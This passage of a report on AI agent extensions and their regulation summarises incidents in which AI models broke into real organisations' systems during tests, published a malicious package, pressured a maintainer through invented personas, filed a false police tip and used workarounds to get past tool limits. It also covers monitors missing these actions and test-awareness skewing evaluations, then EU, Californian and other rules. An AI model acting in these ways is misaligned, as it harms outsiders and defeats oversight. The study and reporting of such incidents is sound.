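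That is still a lot for someone who installs many skills. Fifty skills form 1,225 pairs. If they resembled a random selection from the 651, about 50 pairs would be risky, even though a reviewer had found nothing wrong with any single skill. Many of the risky pairs would have a skill in common, since one skill that sends data out forms a risky pair with every skill that reads private files.

A further experiment makes the danger look smaller. The researchers asked six models from companies other than Anthropic to download and run a program. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills, so the risky pair did not make them more willing. Claude models differed widely in their responses to the same request. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 usually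 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

Many programming agents can already read files and use the internet without any skills, so a new pair of skills often adds no ability they lacked. Checking combinations should help most with tightly restricted agents, where a skill may supply an ability the administrator deliberately left out. Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a thousandth of a second per installation, so there is little reason to skip the check.

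### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed the break-in.

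In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious.

All four cases came from capture-the-flag challenges built by one outside company, Irregular. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave Claude access.

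| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four runs, took data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise |
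| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, then used a password leaked by one of the machines that installed it | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Misread the signs for most of the run, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 machines. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. The damage could have been much worse if the package had reached ordinary programmers.

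### Faulty set-up or misbehaving model?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test was more at fault than the model's behaviour. It had good reasons for this view. Claude had false information about its surroundings, the prompt did not limit which systems it could attack, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards used on its public models, as is normal in such tests. If the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, none of the four break-ins would have occurred.

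By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and found two faults in the models themselves: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and changed one thing at a time. It first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each tool call without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had explicitly done so only about 1% of the time during the incident. The model could identify the evidence but seldom did so in the middle of its task.

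Anthropic then added stronger signs that the target was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Correcting the model's information hardly changed what it did, so a faulty set-up cannot fully explain its actions.

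Mythos 5 stopped trying to publish the package by the original route when a message stated outright that the machine was live and on the public internet. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to attack also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. This suggests that a rule stated only once at the start may not be reliable for agents that run for many hours.

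These experiments are limited because the replays began partway through a run in which the model had already started to misbehave, and because language models judged many of the results. Still, Claude could reach real companies because of the set-up, and much of the reason it carried on was the model's own behaviour.

#### The UK test

In an incident at AISI, the internet access was intentional, which helps to separate the two causes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task and took actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. Most of these actions were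 part of one long effort by a single agent, so the number of affected runs is a better measure than the number of actions.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic had found no coordination of this kind in its own four incidents.

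AISI found faults in its set-up too. Some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, and none told the agent to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

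### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Those tests all told models to attack something. In October, Anthropic reported misbehaviour during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
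- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of Claude's page-reading tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and the behaviour was much less serious than in the cybersecurity incidents.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent a tip through the police department's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam,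 and nobody investigated it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and stressed that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

Both the test and the model were at fault. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A better list would have prevented the tip, but no list can cover every harmful thing an agent might do on a random web page. A person with the same instructions would have known not to invent evidence about a killing. A technical block on sending any form would have been safer than relying on either the list or the model's judgement.

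It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents found, the number of records searched or the frequency of the behaviour. Anthropic was still searching when it published the report.

### How the testers responded

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs. It later added monitoring that can block an action as it happens, strengthened its test environments and set conditions for outside companies that test unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these changes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's records and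 staff. After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some releases, offered some models to selected partners first, or paused some training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

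Cutting off the internet removes the most direct route to outsiders, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Monitoring is less certain to work. When Anthropic tested its controls on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the new live monitoring caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers sold with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated.

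### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to see whether newer models would do the same. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, so it is hard to say how worrying the 30% rate is.

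Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction, making a model look safer than it is. A model that thinks it is being tested may follow the rules more carefully than it would in real work.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and breaks a rule in 3% of all scenarios. If the violations were spread evenly, the violation rate in scenarios where it suspects nothing would also be 3%. If they all came from those scenarios, that rate would be 30%, and if they all came from the other 90%, it would be zero. The overall figure is the same in each case, but the model would behave very differently in real use.

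This makes Mythos 5.2's 3.1% harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate test, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large enough that it probably reflects some real improvement, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if the model did not suspect a test.

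Researchers can compare scenarios where the model mentions a test with those where it does not, but models do not always write down what influences them. Anthropic found, for instance, that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise.

More realistic tests would give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested. Live internet access helps make a test realistic, but it also let the models reach real people and companies. Anthropic has stopped using live internet access in its internal evaluations for now. AISI is trying to keep some of the realism by building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and it will require testers to justify any internet access they grant.

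## European Union rules for models and those who modify them

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves how to change their tests, and OpenAI also writes the rules for its own plugin directory. The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives regulators some power over such decisions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with recent amendments marked, shows that the law covers companies offering models or AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based.

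### Three parties and their duties

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot. Suppose a software company uses OpenAI's model to build a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. OpenAI is the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of the system. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work.

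| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of these, and also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| Provider of a system | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. If the system is high-risk, also manage its risks, state its accuracy and complete a conformity assessment |
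| Deployer | Disclose certain uses, such as deepfakes and emotion recognition. If the system is high-risk, also follow its instructions and have people oversee it |

"Systemic risk" applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic). "High-risk" applies to systems used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, and to some safety components of products.

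A company that provides both a model and a system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has both sets of duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the model. National authorities would supervise the ranking program.

The software company depends on OpenAI for information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that OpenAI keeps the duties concerning the model, but the company building an agent must obtain the documentation and allow for the model's known limitations. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) has each party document what it controls. The software company would document its own fine-tuning data and the files its program consults, and pass on what OpenAI provides about the rest. This is reasonable, since the company can't inspect OpenAI's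 training data, but it means that gaps or errors in OpenAI's documentation will limit the company's risk assessment.

### Where a plugin author stands

The Act has no category for plugin authors. The nearest rule, in Article 25, covers anyone who supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. If the ranking program used the fictional Larkspur's calendar plugin to book interviews, Larkspur would need such an agreement with the program's provider, though it would not need one to offer the plugin to ordinary ChatGPT users.

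The rule exempts tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence. Many skills and MCP servers on public marketplaces probably qualify, so the rule would do little about the kinds of extension that attackers have used most. If a plugin contains its own AI system, the plugin's author could also be that system's provider.

The rules are less clear when an extension changes the purpose of a general assistant. For example, the supermarket's personnel department might install a skill for ranking applicants in an ordinary chatbot. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification produces a high-risk system may become its provider, and that the purpose and risk category of agents can be hard to determine. The supermarket seems more likely to be the provider because it chose to use the chatbot for hiring, but the skill's author wrote the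 instructions that made this possible. The Commission published draft guidelines on identifying high-risk systems in May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

A supermarket that became the provider would need help from the chatbot's developer. The amended Article 25 requires the developer, as the original provider, to share documentation and known failures and to give access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the developer's terms could therefore leave a small employer with duties it has no practical way to fulfil.

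### When fine-tuning makes a customer a provider

A customer that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of the modified model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing power:

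C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

where C is the number of operations used in training. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token. Tuning a model with a trillion weights on ten million tokens, or about 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, would therefore take about

6 × 10^12 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^19 operations

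This is about 1/170,000 of the threshold. The customer would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach it, but Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on just ten examples.

If a customer does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The tuning job above would still be about 55,000 times too small to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

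#### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission wanted a test that many companies could apply easily. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which a company can usually estimate. The Commission concedes that this number is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The Commission expects a modification above the compute threshold to change the model enough to justify new documentation, and to use enough new data for the copyright and training-data rules to matter. It also reasons that the original provider could not foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk. The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed amount would treat small and large models unequally. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications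 may currently meet the threshold and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

These reasons support using the threshold to decide when a model needs new documentation, but they only weakly support using it to judge safety, because a very small fine-tuning run can undo a model's refusals.

The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission can depart from it. A modification that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk would seem to meet the underlying test. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third, so few customers will expect to become providers below that level. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could interpret the Act differently. The threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary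 legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year.

#### Who answers for a small change

The Commission's argument about foresight implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. This could work for a hosted service. The guidelines treat later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. When a customer tunes a model through an API, who controls the weights may help determine who counts as having modified it. OpenAI keeps the weights, so there is a good case that it remains responsible for the tuned versions.

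The gap is wider for open-weight models, because a customer who fine-tunes one on their own hardware controls the weights but stays far below the threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Act does not clearly define an AI model, which leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated.

The test for high-risk systems does not depend on compute. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as substantial only if it was not planned for in the original conformity assessment. If the supermarket retrained the ranking program in an unplanned way, it could take on a provider's duties for the system even if the tuning used very little compute, while having no such duties for the model inside it.

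*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might get around this test by adjusting a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning, then arguing that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same.

### The Code of Practice on tools, tests and incidents

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, but tools still matter because they affect what a model can do.

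| Subject | Place in the chapter | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Measure 2.1, Appendix 1.3 | Consider the model's access to tools as a possible source of systemic risk |
| Realistic tests | Measure 3.2, Appendix 3.2 | Test the model with tools and supporting software like those it will have in use, and with the skill that real attackers could bring |
| Safeguards | Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards that hold up under attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning |
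| Later changes | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 | Run lighter tests at planned points, and revise the model's risk report if a change undermines its conclusions |
| Incidents | Measures 9.1 to 9.3 | Look for serious incidents, document them and report them by fixed deadlines |

The commitment on realistic tests addresses the gap that Zhuang and colleagues found between minimal tools and full agent products. A developer can test a model with its own browser and code interpreter, but not with every combination of extensions that outsiders will publish. It would have to choose a representative sample, including some malicious extensions.

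Measure 7.6 lists further training and access to additional tools as examples of changes that may require a new report. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. Adding one calendar plugin is unlikely to undermine a risk report, but opening a directory to thousands of outside extensions could, particularly if the signatory had tested the model only with its own tools. The signatory first judges whether a change requires a new report, and the AI Office can question that judgement.

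Measure 5.1 also lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. Programmes like those for Claude Mythos and Daybreak therefore fit the Code, but the measure does not specify how to vet applicants.

#### Reporting an incident

Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has two days to submit a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

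Many failures of extensions would fall outside these rules. The European Commission interprets the duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks, and incidents that lead to the other kinds of harm. A leak of one person's email through a poisoned plugin may not be serious enough. The model's provider may also never hear of a break-in at someone else's MCP server, like the one at Mittwald.

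#### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land reported in 2025, and DeepSeek was not on the list.

Signing the Code has limited legal effect. The amending regulation of 2026 confirms that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. But the Commission concentrates its checks on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties and explain how they do so, and they can expect more requests for information.

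### What is enforceable in December 2026

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it did not change the start date of the duties for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Apply from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
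| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, and enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Telling people about AI and marking its output | 2 August 2026 | In force. Systems already on sale by then had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
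| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so Larkspur doesn't yet need a written agreement and the supermarket can't yet become the provider of a high-risk system. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will generally stay exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that adds an extension to an old system will have to decide whether the extension changes the design significantly, and will have a financial reason to decide that it doesn't.

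The ban on intimate images shows that lawmakers can regulate customisable systems without measuring compute. It covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that predictably do so without significant technical modification if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Deployers break the law if they use a system for this purpose, including by getting round its safeguards. A similar rule for weakened refusals would be harder to write, because it is easier to recognise a prohibited image than a model that refuses too little.

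#### Enforcement so far

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. The software company can use the last of these if a model's documentation is inadequate.

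The break-ins during cybersecurity tests have become an early test of the law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

The European Commission's guidelines support both sides. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main training run, and the systemic-risk duties last throughout that life. The exclusion is therefore easier to invoke for Anthropic's internal research model than for Opus 4.7, which customers could already use.

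On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies.

It has few people for anything more ambitious. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. National supervision of systems has developed even more slowly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point.

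### California, the US standards agency and Singapore

Outside the European Union, California has a binding law for developers of the largest models. NIST and Singapore address agents and their tools more directly but impose no duties.

| | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | Does it reach extensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the largest models | Only indirectly, through the developer's own risk management |
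| NIST's work on agents | No | Companies and researchers who build, deploy or study agents | Yes, as part of the agent system |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Yes, through advice on tools and permissions |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

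The developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards SB 53's threshold. A customer's small tuning job does not make the customer a frontier developer, and a plugin author has no duties under the law. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's AI Act, whose application to unreleased models is disputed.

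In a January 2026 notice, NIST asked for evidence about securing agents, including their tools and permissions. In February the agency began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage voluntary standards for secure agents that can work together. A company can ignore these standards unless a customer, a contract or a later law requires them.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is for organisations that build or buy AI agents. It recommends limiting each agent's tools and data to what its task requires, requiring human approval at important points, and testing and monitoring the whole agent. It also discusses MCP. Under this advice, the supermarket would check what a ranking skill could access before installing it, but the skill's author would not have to answer the supermarket's questions.
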